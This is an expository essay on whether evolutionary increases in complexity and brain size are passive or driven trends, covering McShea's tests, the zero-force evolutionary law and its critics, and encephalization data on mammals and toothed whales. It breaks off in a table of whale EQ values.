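# Passive and driven trends in the evolution of complexity, and whether intelligence was to be expected

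## What is the difference between a passive and a driven trend, and how can they be told apart?

An evolutionary trend is a lasting change in one direction in some trait of a group of organisms, such as body size or the number of kinds of cell. Palaeobiologists divide these trends into two kinds. In a passive trend, the group's average rises because the group starts at a lower limit and can only spread upwards. In a driven trend, change tends to be upwards across most of the group. The difference affects how much we should have expected intelligence to evolve on Earth, and attempts to judge from evolution how hard human-level artificial intelligence is to build.

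Most of the work on the distinction concerns complexity. The most complex organisms have become more complex since life began, yet bacteria still flourish. Lamarck raised this problem some two hundred years ago, as Ekstig (2014) recounts in *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans*, when he asked why living things have not all reached the top of the scale if nature pushes them up it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (2001) noted in *The Pattern of Life's History* that single-celled creatures had the planet to themselves for five-sixths of the history of life, which is odd if a steady push towards complexity was at work.

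Few biologists had checked whether complexity increases in evolution. In his literature review *Complexity and evolution*, the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea (1991) found a consensus at least a century old that it does, but almost no empirical evidence.

### Terms

A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants, here usually a chain of species. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, such as the mammals. A lower limit, or floor, is the smallest value a trait can have. For example, no organism has fewer than one cell. Gould called the floor the "left wall" because graphs put the smallest values on the left.

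McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, defines complexity as the number of different types of parts in a system, or of different interactions among them. Where parts grade into one another, as the bones of a spine do, complexity is how much they differ. The definition ignores function, so a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. Leaving function out avoids a scale based on human abilities, which would put humans at the top whatever the facts were. It also allows complexity to be measured separately from intelligence, which is necessary for testing whether complex animals are more intelligent.

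Even this narrow definition covers four measures: the number of parts at a single scale, the number of interactions at a single scale, the levels of nesting among parts (such as cells within organs within organisms), and the levels of nesting among interactions. An animal may score high on one and low on another, so McShea thinks the question of whether a human is more complex overall than a trilobite has no answer.

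### The wall and the drunkard

In his 1996 book *Full House*, Gould answered the puzzle with the analogy of a drunkard staggering along a pavement with the wall of a bar on one side. Each lurch is as likely to take him towards the wall as away from it, but he cannot pass through the wall, so his expected distance from it grows. On this account, life began close to the minimum complexity an organism can have, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. Bacteria stayed simple because nothing in particular pushed them to become more complex. Gould called the growing complexity of the most complex organisms "a passive consequence of growth in a system with no directional bias" (quoted by Ekstig).

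Ekstig does not accept Gould's analogy with a drunkard's walk. A drunkard keeps crossing his own tracks, whereas most species hardly change during their existence, and large reversals towards simplicity seem to him rare outside parasites. The stability of most species does little to weaken Gould's argument, which is about the direction of changes, not their frequency. Lineages that rarely change will still diffuse, only more slowly. Rare reversals would be a real difficulty for the argument, but whether they are rare still has to be measured. McShea points out that the number of skull bones has fallen in vertebrates, and that nobody can say whether gains or losses predominate without an unbiased sample.

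In 1994 McShea turned the metaphor into a general classification, crediting earlier work by Steven Stanley and Daniel Fisher. Mix (2022) reproduces the definitions in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*. In a driven trend, the mean rises because a force, which may appear as a bias in the direction of change, acts on lineages "throughout the space in which diversification occurs". In a passive trend, there is no such pervasive force, and the mean rises because a boundary, or some other irregularity in a limited region, blocks change in one direction. The review article *Evolutionary Trends* uses the same criterion, describing the forces as homogeneous in a driven trend, where they push most lineages the same way, and heterogeneous in a passive one.

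Despite its name, a passive trend can occur even when natural selection acts strongly on every lineage. Selection may remove organs that a parasite no longer needs and add specialised limbs to a crustacean, but the trend is passive as long as such changes do not add up to an overall bias. Selection can even create the floor on complexity, if organisms simpler than a certain level do not survive.

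"Driven" is also misleading because it suggests that selection must cause the trend. A bias can also come from the variation that organisms produce. If an animal has a row of identical limbs, almost any change to one of them makes the row more varied, whether or not the change is useful. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later built a general principle on this idea, the zero-force evolutionary law. Mix would prefer to drop the language of driving altogether, since environments do not steer and random processes are not inactive. He would ask instead whether change is consistently biased over some period and some set of lineages. He also cites the palaeobiologist John Alroy, who thinks the real question is which mechanisms produce a trend and at what level they operate. Classifying a trend as passive or driven narrows down the possible causes but does not identify one.

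### A worked example

A simple case shows how passive and driven trends differ and why they are easy to confuse. In it, 1,000 independent lineages all start at a floor of 0. At each step, every lineage moves up or down by one unit, except that a lineage at the floor stays there if it would have moved down. No lineage splits or dies out. The approximate results are as follows.

| Chance of moving up | Steps | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
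|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 0 | 16 | 66 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 0 | 32 | 130 |
| 55% | 400 | near 0 | 45 | 105 |
| 55% | 1,600 | 40 | 165 | 290 |

With even odds, the mean and the maximum rise even though lineages have no tendency to increase. After *t* steps, a lineage's position is roughly √*t* times the absolute value of a draw from the standard bell curve. The mean is therefore √(2*t*/π), or about 0.8√*t*. The maximum is about 3.3√*t*, a level that about one lineage in a thousand exceeds. Both grow with the square root of time, so doubling them takes four times as many steps.

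Adding lineages raises the maximum much less. A million lineages instead of a thousand would raise the maximum at 400 steps from 66 to just under 100, because the maximum grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of lineages. This holds only if the number of lineages stays fixed over time. If lineages multiply exponentially, the logarithm grows in proportion to time, and the maximum can rise steadily instead of slowing down.

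A rising maximum is thus very weak evidence of a drive. McShea made the same point with a computer model in which lineages could also split and go extinct. The maximum rose in every version except the one with a ceiling. It rose even in a version with neither a floor nor a bias, where the average had no tendency to change.

With a 55% chance of moving up, the bias raises a lineage by 0.1 units per step on average, while chance spreads the lineages out in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Early on, the spread is larger than the average rise, so a few lineages remain near the floor. The rise eventually exceeds the spread, and by 1,600 steps no lineages remain near the floor.

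At 400 steps, though, a palaeontologist would see a rising mean and a minimum that has hardly moved, which is what a passive trend looks like. The mean of 45 is well above the 16 that even odds produce, but only someone who knows how often the lineages change can make that comparison. An unbiased group that took steps about eight times as often would have the same mean. A weaker drive takes longer to detect, because the time needed grows with the inverse square of the bias. At 51%, the group takes about 10,000 steps to reach the stage that the 55% group reached after 400. Its mean is then about 225, compared with 80 for an unbiased group, and its minimum is still within a few units of the floor.

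### Three tests

The simplest test is whether the minimum complexity in a clade rises over time. If it does, the trend is probably driven, since diffusion from a lower limit leaves some lineages close to it. A stable minimum fits a passive trend, but it also fits a weak or intermittent drive. McShea's model included a group in which strong upward jumps were rare, so simple forms persisted although the trend as a whole was driven. The survival of bacteria therefore rules out little more than a strong and sustained push on all lineages. A rising minimum can also be misleading, because a clade that is losing species may lose its simplest members by chance, which raises the minimum without any bias toward complexity.

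Comparing ancestors with their descendants is a more direct test. Increases and decreases in complexity should be about equally common in a passive trend, while increases should predominate in a driven one. However, the ancestors have to be some way above the minimum possible complexity. As *Evolutionary Trends* explains, under either kind of trend the descendants of a very simple ancestor will probably be more complex than it was.

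A small sample can also hide a weak bias. If the chance of an increase at each step is 55%, 100 single-step comparisons will contain about 55 increases, but with no bias there would still be 55 or more nearly one time in five. Pairs separated by more steps show the bias more clearly, but it is easier to be wrong about whether one descended from the other. Palaeontologists can seldom identify a true ancestor, so they use an earlier member of the same genus, a living species that seems to have changed little, or a statistical reconstruction. The test can also miss a trend caused by sorting among lineages. If complex species split more often or last longer than simple ones, average complexity will rise even if descendants are no more complex than their ancestors.

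The subclade test needs only species from a single moment. A clade that has diffused away from a floor has a skewed distribution, with many species near the floor and a long tail to the right. A smaller clade within the tail is far from the floor, so in a passive trend its own distribution should be roughly symmetrical. If it has the same long right tail as the whole clade, something is probably driving the trend throughout the range.

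McShea's version of the test gave a verdict of one kind or the other. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, replaced this with a division into shares. For each subclade, let *d* be the distance of its mean from the mean of the whole clade, *v* its variance (its average squared spread) and *s* the average cubed deviation of its species from its own mean. The average cubed deviation in the whole clade, which is its skewness before any rescaling, is then the average of

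*d*³ + 3*dv* + *s*

over the subclades, with larger subclades counting for more. The term *d*³ comes from differences between subclades. The term 3*dv* is large when the subclades further to the right are also more variable. Only *s*, the skewness inside subclades, counts as the driven share, and Wang assigns the other two to passive change.

This method can miss a driven trend. In the worked example, the biased lineages spread out almost symmetrically once they are clear of the floor, because many small independent steps add up to a bell curve. They would show almost no skewness, even though they all have the same upward bias. The results also depend on how the clade is divided, since subclades skewed in opposite directions cancel out and a very large subclade can outweigh the rest.

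Scale affects all of these tests. *Evolutionary Trends* describes how a clade may show a driven trend overall while each group within it diffuses. Conversely, groups driven in opposite directions can together produce a passive spread. Anyone who calls a trend passive or driven needs to specify the clade and the period.

### What measurement has found for complexity

McShea's 1996 review covered the evidence then available for animals. The only measure that applied to all of them was the number of cell types. The maximum number rose early in the Phanerozoic, the roughly 540 million years in which animal fossils are abundant, and the mean very probably rose too. After that, the data were consistent with almost any pattern, partly because anatomists had studied vertebrate cells much more closely than those of other animals. The minimum stayed constant, which does not distinguish a passive trend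 from a driven one.

Studies of particular groups gave conflicting results. Among free-living aquatic arthropods, the number of different types of leg pair rose for about half of the Phanerozoic and then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a time, which suggests a driven trend. Living in colonies became more common among sponges but less common among corals. McShea was also uneasy about how researchers had chosen their groups, because in most cases they could have foreseen a trend before measuring anything. He called his own position "an emphatic agnosticism".

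Backbones have become the standard test case because vertebrae are a row of comparable parts. In the early 1990s McShea measured vertebrae along six dimensions in five groups of mammals: squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. According to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*, he compared ancestors and descendants about 30 million years apart, and most comparisons showed no significant increase or decrease in complexity. Since the simplest vertebrate spines had also stayed at about the level of fish, he judged the trend passive. One weakness is that some of the "ancestors" were relatives that had supposedly changed little, and they may not represent the real ancestors well.

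In *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity of the mammalian vertebral column*, Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) included fossils from before the first mammals. They took 15 measurements from each vertebra between the top of the neck and the hips in 35 living mammals and 15 extinct synapsids, the wider group from which mammals arose. They then fitted seven models of evolution to the results, including an unbiased random walk and a random walk with a uniform upward trend.

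Those two models came last, and the one with the upward trend did worse than the one without. In the best model, the value towards which lineages evolved rose in two steps. The larger step came with the cynodonts, close forerunners of mammals, in the late Permian, over 250 million years ago. The smaller came in the Cretaceous, in the branch of placental mammals that includes horses, rodents and primates. This model had a weight of 0.89 out of 1, based on a statistical score that balances fit against the number of parameters. Jones and colleagues suspect that selection for stamina caused the steps.

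This is good evidence against a steady, uniform drive in mammal backbones. It is weaker evidence against a passive trend in McShea's sense, because the random walk the team fitted had a rate and a starting value but no lower limit. Rare jumps that usually go upwards would count as a driven trend on the largest scale, but two jumps are too few to show that they usually do.

*Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (Li, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study, with 1,136 living species. The team counted the vertebrae in each region of the spine, rather than measuring shapes, and calculated the total and how evenly the vertebrae were spread across the regions. A southern long-nosed armadillo, with 7 neck, 9 chest and 5 lower-back vertebrae, scores 0.97 for evenness. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has more vertebrae (6, 23 and 3) but scores only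 0.69.

Li and colleagues estimated ancestral values from the family tree and found that increases in these indices significantly outnumbered decreases and were larger on average, which looks like a driven trend. When they applied Wang's method, however, skewness within groups made up only about 25% to 32% of the total. They concluded that the trends were mainly passive, with some driven components.

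Both halves of that result are uncertain. Wang's method can miss a symmetrical bias, so the driven share may be too low. On the other side, reconstructions of ancestors from living species alone are least reliable when there has been a trend, which is the case at issue. The study also measured something different from the two before it, and the counts of vertebrae in a spine can become more even without the vertebrae becoming more different in shape. Outside mammals, Li and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that supported a driven trend in complexity, a study of how specialised the limbs of crustaceans have become.

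An overall trend in average complexity therefore remains largely undemonstrated, as does any general answer about whether such a trend is passive or driven. McShea called for a shift from theory to measurement in 1991, but Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025) say in *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* that this has not yet happened. McShea (2021) still regarded a trend in the number of types of parts as uncertain at most levels of organisation. He found unambiguous evidence only for a rise in the maximum number of nested levels, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled organisms, and the mechanism behind that rise is unknown. There is some evidence that when a new level appears, the units inside it lose some of their own types of parts.

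## What does the zero-force evolutionary law say, and does it explain brains?

If complexity does have an upward bias, one possible cause is the zero-force evolutionary law, which McShea and Brandon set out in their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*. According to the law, things that start out alike tend to become different as random changes accumulate, even without natural selection for complexity. Brandon and McShea (2020), in *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory*, give the law the same role in biology that Newton's first law of motion has in physics, which is to describe what happens when no forces act.

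The law covers diversity as well as complexity. Brandon and McShea regard these as the same quantity, variance, with diversity measured among organisms or species and complexity among the parts of an organism.

### The special and general versions

Under the special version, diversity and complexity increase on average in systems with variation and heredity when no selection, constraint or other force acts on either. The general version also covers systems where such forces do act. The tendency to increase is always present, but selection, constraints and other forces may oppose it or add to it.

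The special version can hold even when selection is acting, despite the words "zero force". It still holds for height if selection acts only on an unrelated trait such as colour. It even holds if selection acts on height in two species, as long as it acts independently in each. It excludes only selection that directly favours similarity or difference.

McShea and Brandon's usual illustration is a picket fence. The pickets are nearly identical when new. Then one loses a chip of paint, a pollen grain sticks to another and a passing animal dents a third. In *Complexity*, a page on his website, McShea applies the same reasoning to the segments of a worm. A mutation alters one segment, the worm's descendants inherit the change, and later mutations alter other segments in other ways. Without heredity, the differences could not build up over generations.

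### Two parts changing at random

Suppose two identical parts each independently become one unit longer or shorter at every step, with even odds. The difference in their lengths changes by two units when one grows and the other shrinks, which happens half the time, and otherwise stays the same. The square of the difference therefore grows by an average of 2 per step. After 100 steps its expected value is 200, so a typical difference is √200, or about 14 units.

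Yet once the parts differ, the next step is as likely to narrow the gap as to widen it. A gap of 10 has a 25% chance of becoming 12, a 25% chance of becoming 8 and a 50% chance of staying at 10, so the average gap stays at 10. The average squared gap rises from 100 to 102 only because widening to 12 adds 44 to the square, while narrowing to 8 removes 36.

Over longer periods the odds do favour divergence, because the gap between the two parts can widen without limit, but once it narrows to zero any further change widens it again. If the parts have been changing for 100 steps, then after another 100 the gap is about twice as likely to be wider as narrower.

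The bias in each step is larger when there are more parts. If ten parts have been changing in this way for 100 steps, about 56% of further steps will increase the variance among them, compared with about 69% for 100 parts. These percentages fall towards 50% as the parts become more different.

### What "tendency" means

A tendency in this sense is a pressure towards an outcome that may never happen. McShea compares it to leaning against his house, which gives the house a tendency to fall down even though it does not move.

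Brandon and McShea illustrate the point with a reptile's row of ten teeth, each 20 mm long at the start. Every tooth grows or shrinks by 1 mm per step at random. With no limits, the expected variance after 30 steps is 30. But if teeth shorter than about 15 mm cannot pierce an important food, and the jaw has no room for teeth longer than about 25 mm, the teeth diverge for about ten steps and then largely stop. If their lengths are spread evenly between these limits, the variance is only about 10. The tendency to diverge remains, and if the diet changed so that short teeth were no longer a handicap, the teeth would start to diverge again.

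The difference between 30 and 10 measures how strongly selection and constraint oppose complexity. McShea, Wang and Brandon (2019), in *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law*, developed this idea into equations for the probability that diversity or complexity will have increased after a given time, and for the expected size of the increase. There is one set of equations for changes in discrete steps and another for continuous change. Biologists can use them to divide an observed change into the part that the law accounts for and a remainder due to selection and constraint. The equations give the size and direction of the remainder but do not identify its cause.

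To use the equations, you need to know how large the random changes are and how often they occur. You also need many parts or lineages. In the two-part example, chance alone leaves the gap between the parts at half its typical size or less nearly 40% of the time, so a single pair of similar parts is not evidence of selection for similarity.

Duclos, Hendrikse and Jamniczky (2019), in *Investigating the evolution and development of biological complexity*, treat the law as a null model, a baseline for comparison, and note that organisms are seldom if ever free of selection and constraint. Brandon and McShea agree that complexity faces strong opposition, and argue that its actual history makes sense only if selection has acted against it fairly consistently. McShea finds it puzzling that mammals have only about 250 cell types, when they have billions of cells and each could in principle be unique.

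### Is this a passive or a driven trend?

Under the zero-force law, every lineage should tend to become more complex, even one well above the minimum complexity, because the parts within each organism are diverging. Fleming and McShea (2013), in *Drosophila mutants suggest a strong drive toward complexity in evolution*, describe the law as a drive present in all lineages at all times. If nothing opposed it, it would produce a driven trend without any selection for complexity.

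The two ideas are easy to confuse because both involve random spreading. Gould describes lineages spreading out along a scale of complexity, whereas McShea and Brandon describe the parts of an organism spreading out along a scale such as length, with the amount of spread being the organism's complexity. Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026) merge the two in *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* when they describe the law as "passively expanding maximum complexity over time".

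With only two parts, though, the distinction does not fully hold. The gap between them behaves like the drunkard's distance from the wall, and its average grows only because the gap cannot shrink when it is at zero. There is an upward push at every level of complexity only if complexity is measured by the squared gap or there are many parts.

### The fruit-fly test

Fleming and McShea looked for the tendency in laboratory mutants of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Laboratory flies are safe from predators and have plenty of food, so selection is much weaker than in the wild. If the law is right, mutants should on average be more complex than normal flies.

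The pair examined descriptions of 1,955 mutants and could use 916 of them. They recorded changes in the number of part types, the number of colours and shape, counting shapes less like a sphere as more complex. They did this for large parts, such as wings and legs, and smaller ones, such as leg segments and bristles. If a mutation altered one wing, the fly gained a part type because it now had two kinds of wing. If both wings changed in the same way, its complexity stayed the same. If both disappeared, it lost a part type.

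| Measure | Level | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part types | Large parts | 144 | 24 |
| Part types | Smaller parts | 119 | 55 |
| Shape | Large parts | 485 | 39 |
| Shape | Smaller parts | 32 | 3 |
| Colour | Large parts | 85 | 6 |
| Colour | Smaller parts | 6 | 20 |

Gains significantly outnumbered losses on every measure except the colour of smaller parts, where losses were more common. The part-type result came almost entirely from mutations with variable effects, which Fleming and McShea classed as weakly constrained. For large parts, these mutants had 114 gains and 12 losses, compared with 13 gains and 12 losses in mutants with uniform effects.

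They took this contrast as further support for the law, but the argument is partly circular. They counted a mutation that shortened some legs irregularly as adding new types of leg, and they also treated irregular effects as the sign of weak constraint. Some of the flies' traits were also at or near their minimum complexity. Normal wings are transparent, so they can gain colours but not lose any. A fly's two wings also start out identical, like the two parts in the example before their first step, so any difference between them is an increase. The experiment is therefore good evidence that matching parts easily become different, but it provides little evidence on whether parts that already differ keep diverging.

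Some selection also acted on the mutants, since they had to survive to adulthood. If mutations that remove parts kill embryos more often than mutations that add them, many losses will be missing from the records. Fleming and McShea discuss this possibility but, for lack of evidence either way, assume no such bias.

### Does nothing happen when nothing happens?

Several philosophers reject the law itself. Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, imagine a population in which half the members carry one version of a gene and half carry another. Neither version has an advantage, and there is no mutation. Chance differences in who reproduces, known as genetic drift, will eventually eliminate one version, so variation falls from its maximum to zero without any selection.

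McShea and Brandon had replied to this example in their 2010 book by calling it a case of constraint, because a lost variant cannot come back without mutation. But they also regard mutation as a force. Barrett and colleagues argue that every population then has either a force (mutation) or a constraint (no mutation), so the special version of the law can never apply. They argue that if mutation is not a force, the law is false, because a population with very little mutation will also tend to lose variation when its variants start out equally common.

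In another of their examples, selection acts on two populations with average heights of 3 feet 1 inch and 6 feet 11 inches. It moves each towards its own optimum, drawn at random from between 3 and 7 feet. The populations start 46 inches apart, but two optima drawn this way differ by only 16 inches on average, and by more than 46 inches less than 0.2% of the time. The populations will therefore almost certainly converge, even though selection acts on them independently.

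The dispute is partly about what counts as the default state of a population. McShea and Brandon say that drift is not a force because it has no direction. Barrett and colleagues cite the view that it does have one, since it tends to reduce genetic variation within a population. They propose instead a law of stasis, which says that trait frequencies stay the same when there is no selection, drift, mutation or migration. They add that this is true whether or not drift counts as a force. Luque's *The Principle of Stasis* (2016) also defends stasis as the default. The fact that drift occurs in every real population does not make it the default, just as Newton did not make falling the default behaviour of objects even though gravity is universal.

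Brandon and McShea first replied in *Four solutions for four puzzles* (2012), saying that Barrett and colleagues had misunderstood several crucial points. Their 2020 book addresses the same issues without citing these critics. Brandon and McShea argue that observation cannot directly settle the choice of default. Aristotle thought that the natural state of objects was rest and Newton thought it was constant velocity, and a pen lying on a desk fits both theories. Physicists adopted Newton's because it worked better. Brandon and McShea accept that a system without constraints is conceptually impossible, since having any property is a kind of constraint, but they maintain that the special version needs only the absence of forces and constraints that act on diversity or complexity.

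This is a reasonable defence where traits can vary without limit. Barrett and colleagues had already agreed that populations whose heights drift without limit will on average move apart, however different they are at the start. But the defence does not answer their two examples, where variation falls because the possibilities are limited. Brandon and McShea could call those limits constraints, like the size of the jaw in the tooth example. But if anything that prevents divergence counts as a constraint, no observation could count against the law. McShea writes that finding no net trend in complexity would not refute it, but would suggest that powerful forces had blocked the tendency. The law is therefore testable only where biologists can measure those forces separately or, as with the fruit flies, weaken them.

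### How strong is the tendency?

Mohan Matthen's review, also titled *Biology's First Law*, is more concerned with how much the law explains. One of his examples is an outdoor mural painted in coloured dots. As the paint wears off, the regions of the wall become more alike, while the molecules of paint scatter and become more different in position. Whether diversity rises or falls therefore depends on whether one compares regions or molecules. Matthen acknowledges that a mural has no heredity and so lies outside the law. The 2020 book also contains an answer, because Brandon and McShea limit their claim to things that evolve independently, whereas weather pushes every part of a mural towards the same bare wall.

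Matthen's more serious objection is that nobody knows how strong the tendency is, and it might be very weak unless selection amplifies it. McShea and Brandon had used the law to explain the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many animal groups over 500 million years ago, arguing that each lineage was adapting to different opportunities. Matthen responds that such adaptation is simply natural selection.

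The 2020 book includes independent selection in the law's scope, so selection may cause all the change in each lineage while the law describes only their divergence. To answer Matthen's question about the law's strength, the book offers a quantitative version, which gives the expected divergence once the rate and size of the random changes are known. For most traits they are not known, so the question is still largely open. Shanahan (2011), in *Diversity and Complexity are Easy*, was more favourable and thought the law deserved to be taken seriously as a fundamental principle, even if it was not quite on the level of Newton's.

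### Are mutations biased towards simplicity?

The tendency might be weak partly because the same genes help to build many parts of an animal, so a single mutation can change them all alike. If the two parts in the earlier example move in the same direction 95% of the time instead of half the time, the expected squared gap grows by only 0.2 per step, and the typical gap after 100 steps is about 4.5 instead of 14. Shared development, along with selection against complexity, may help explain why mammals have so few cell types.

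Some researchers go further and argue that mutations favour simple forms. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested an upper limit on the probability that a mutation turns form *x* into form *y*:

P(*x* → *y*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*y*|*x*) − *b*)

Here *K*(*y*|*x*) is the amount of extra information needed to describe *y* once *x* is known, and *a* and *b* are constants. When *a* has its default value of about 1, each extra bit of information halves the limit. Changing every segment of a worm in the same way takes much less extra information than changing each one differently. Dingle and colleagues tried the formula on five computer models, including one of how ringed seals' teeth develop, and found the bias in all of them except perhaps a simplified model of proteins.

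Dera and colleagues use the same idea to help explain which body shapes exist. They reduced images of 944 specimens from 839 living species, ranging from bacteria to trees, to silhouettes and branching skeletons, and compared these with 15,389 artificial shapes. Living things occupied only about 0.04% of the range of possibilities. Highly uneven shapes, such as a small dense body surrounded by long, sparse appendages, were largely missing. Dera and colleagues attribute this to physical and metabolic limits and to a general bias towards simplicity, in which random mutations tend to make already complex forms simpler.

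That conflicts with the zero-force law, since Brandon and McShea expect complexity to keep increasing even when parts are already very different. The silhouettes cannot settle the question because they show which shapes exist today, but not which mutations occurred and failed to spread. The direct support for the bias comes from theory and from models of development. These researchers also measure complexity by the geometry of a shape or the information needed to describe it, whereas McShea counts part types. A better test would be to repeat the fruit-fly study on animals whose parts already differ greatly.

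### Why complexity is not enough for a brain

Even if McShea and Brandon are right about complexity, brains must also function, and structures often have one of these properties without the other. Red blood cells are well adapted for carrying oxygen but are not complex. Most of the new part types in the mutant flies were defects, such as mismatched wings. McShea himself says that eyes and brains are functional as well as complex, and that selection is the only known mechanism that produces function in evolution.

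Random differentiation may still supply selection with raw material. Fleming and McShea give the example of owls whose left and right ears differ, which helps them judge the height of a sound's source. They think the asymmetry probably began by chance. New parts can also become necessary without being an improvement. In fungi, one protein ring originally had two types of component. The gene for one of them duplicated, and random changes in the copy produced a third type. The ring worked as well as before, but further random changes left it unable to work without the new component, and selection then preserved all three. Brains could have acquired some of their cell types in similar ways.

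McShea and Brandon's 2010 book suggests, more boldly, that selection might produce a working organ by removing parts from an organism that has a great many kinds. Similarly, instead of placing one stone at a time, a builder can make an arch by piling up so many varied stones that the pile happens to contain one, then clearing away the rest. Matthen sees no reason to think that mutation produces enough variety for selection to work this way. The difficulty is especially great for brains, because neurons must connect in particular ways to control behaviour, and becoming different from one another does not connect them. The zero-force law may help to explain why a brain has many kinds of cell, but not why it can think.

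## Did intelligence increase by diffusion or by selection?

Fossils do not preserve thoughts, but skulls preserve the size of brains, so palaeontologists use brain size to trace the history of intelligence. Large animals have large brains simply because they are large. The usual measure is therefore the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. In the version that Harry Jerison, a specialist in fossil brains, published in 1973, the expected mass in grams is

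0.12 × (body mass in grams)^0.67

An average mammal has an EQ of about 1, and humans have an EQ of about 7.

EQ is least reliable for very large animals. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kg, more than any other animal's, yet its EQ is only about 0.6. This is partly because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship between the logarithms of brain and body mass. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) compared 4,679 species, from insects to whales, and found a curve instead. Brain mass rises more slowly with body mass among large animals than among small ones. For a sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg, while the curve predicts about 7 kg. By the curve, the whale's brain is slightly larger than expected for its size.

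Even a corrected measure of brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. *Children of time* (Mussini 2023) points out that relative brain size correlates with tool use, innovation and problem-solving in many groups of animals. But insects with brains of around 100,000 neurons can learn concepts, recognise individuals and use tools, according to Dornhaus in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*. Having one such skill is also a poor predictor of having the others.

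### How likely is intelligence under diffusion?

Large brains might have evolved without any general selection for intelligence. Bogonovich (2011), in *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame*, calls this the diffusion hypothesis and draws on McShea's work on passive trends. The lower limit in this case is a relative brain size of zero. If human-like intelligence requires a lineage to pass some threshold, and enough lineages are spreading away from the lower limit, one of them is almost certain to pass it.

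Whether a lineage is "almost bound" to pass the threshold depends on how high the threshold is. In the earlier random walk with even odds, about 12 of the 1,000 lineages are above 100 after 1,600 steps, so at least one is practically certain to be. The chance that any is above 200 is only about 1 in 1,700. The typical spread at that point is 40 units, so the two thresholds are 2.5 and 5 times the spread, and the tail of a bell curve thins very quickly between them.

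Changing the conditions alters the chance of passing 200 by very different amounts.

| Chance of moving up | Lineages | Steps | Chance that at least one stands above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,600 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 1,600 | a little over 40% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 6,400 | practically certain (about 12 do) |
| 55% | 1,000 | 1,600 | practically certain (nearly 200 do) |

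A passive trend can make human-like intelligence nearly certain or very unlikely, depending on how far such intelligence lies from the starting point compared with how far lineages typically spread. Nobody knows how these two distances compare.

### The rise in the highest EQ

In 1983 the palaeontologist Dale Russell plotted the highest known EQ at various dates over some 540 million years and found a steady rise. Mussini gives the equation of Russell's line as

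ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − *t*) − 6.23

where *t* is the time in millions of years before the present. On this line the highest EQ doubles about every 51 million years.

Diffusion by a fixed number of lineages would not produce Russell's line, because the maximum would rise more and more slowly. Bogonovich's analysis suggested that diffusion might not be enough. Mussini argues that the number of lineages has grown exponentially, which would keep the pace steady. But a steady pace in that model adds the same amount to the maximum in each period, whereas Russell's line multiplies it by the same factor. The two agree only if brains tend to change by a percentage of their current size. That is plausible, but the exponential growth in lineages is disputed. Some palaeontologists think that the number of species levelled off and that uneven sampling of fossils hides this.

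McShea remarked that a maximum produced by chance should rise more erratically than Russell's does. The rise should be smoother when there are more independent lineages. With 1,000 of them, the maximum after 1,600 steps would usually fall between about 110 and 150, so its rise would look fairly smooth. Real lineages are less independent because they share ancestors, which strengthens McShea's point. However, Russell's data are too sparse to show how smooth the rise was. For the period before about 250 million years ago, he used living animals, such as the lamprey and the coelacanth, as stand-ins for extinct ones, and three of his latest points are species of *Homo*.

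The maximum is also poor evidence about lineages in general. Lineweaver (2007) argues in *Paleontological Tests* that researchers chose to study EQ because humans have the highest one. Any extreme trait will appear to have increased if one traces it back through the ancestors of the species that has it. Elephants, for example, have longer noses than their living relatives. A graph of their ancestors would show noses getting longer, but this would not be evidence that evolution generally favours long noses.

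In Jerison's data, Lineweaver finds that most groups kept about the same EQ after they split from the human line. The exceptions are birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores. Lineweaver attributes the exceptions to shared ancestry, since all these animals inherited much the same genes for building heads and brains. Those genes may explain why several groups could enlarge their brains in similar ways, but not why their brains grew, because the same genes would have allowed them to shrink. The groups whose EQ stayed about the same are better evidence against a general drive, although each line on the graph averages many species and so hides the differences among them.

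Jerison also found little increase in EQ among the native land mammals of South America, which was isolated for much of the past 60 million years. A drive that worked everywhere should have enlarged their brains too. One proposed explanation is that these animals had little contact with species from larger and more varied land masses. If so, selection for larger brains may be common, but only where competition is strong enough.

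### Whales and dolphins

A better test is to count increases and decreases within a group. Marino, McShea and Uhen (2004), in *Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales*, did this for 210 specimens from 62 species, covering 47 million years. They scanned 66 fossil skulls to measure braincase volume, and estimated body mass from the width of the joint between skull and neck. They averaged the logarithms of EQ, and the last column gives those averages converted back to EQ.

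| Group | Period | Mean log₁₀ EQ | Equivalent EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeocetes (the earliest whales) | Eocene | −0.339 | 0.46 |
| Toothed whales | 27 million years ago | 0.312 | 2.1 |
| Toothed whales | 14 million years ago | 0.404 | 2.5 |
| Toothed whales | Today | 0.402 | 2.5 |
| Dolphins and close relatives | Middle Miocene | 0.546 | 3.5 |
| Dolphins and close relatives | Today | 0.516 | 3.3 |

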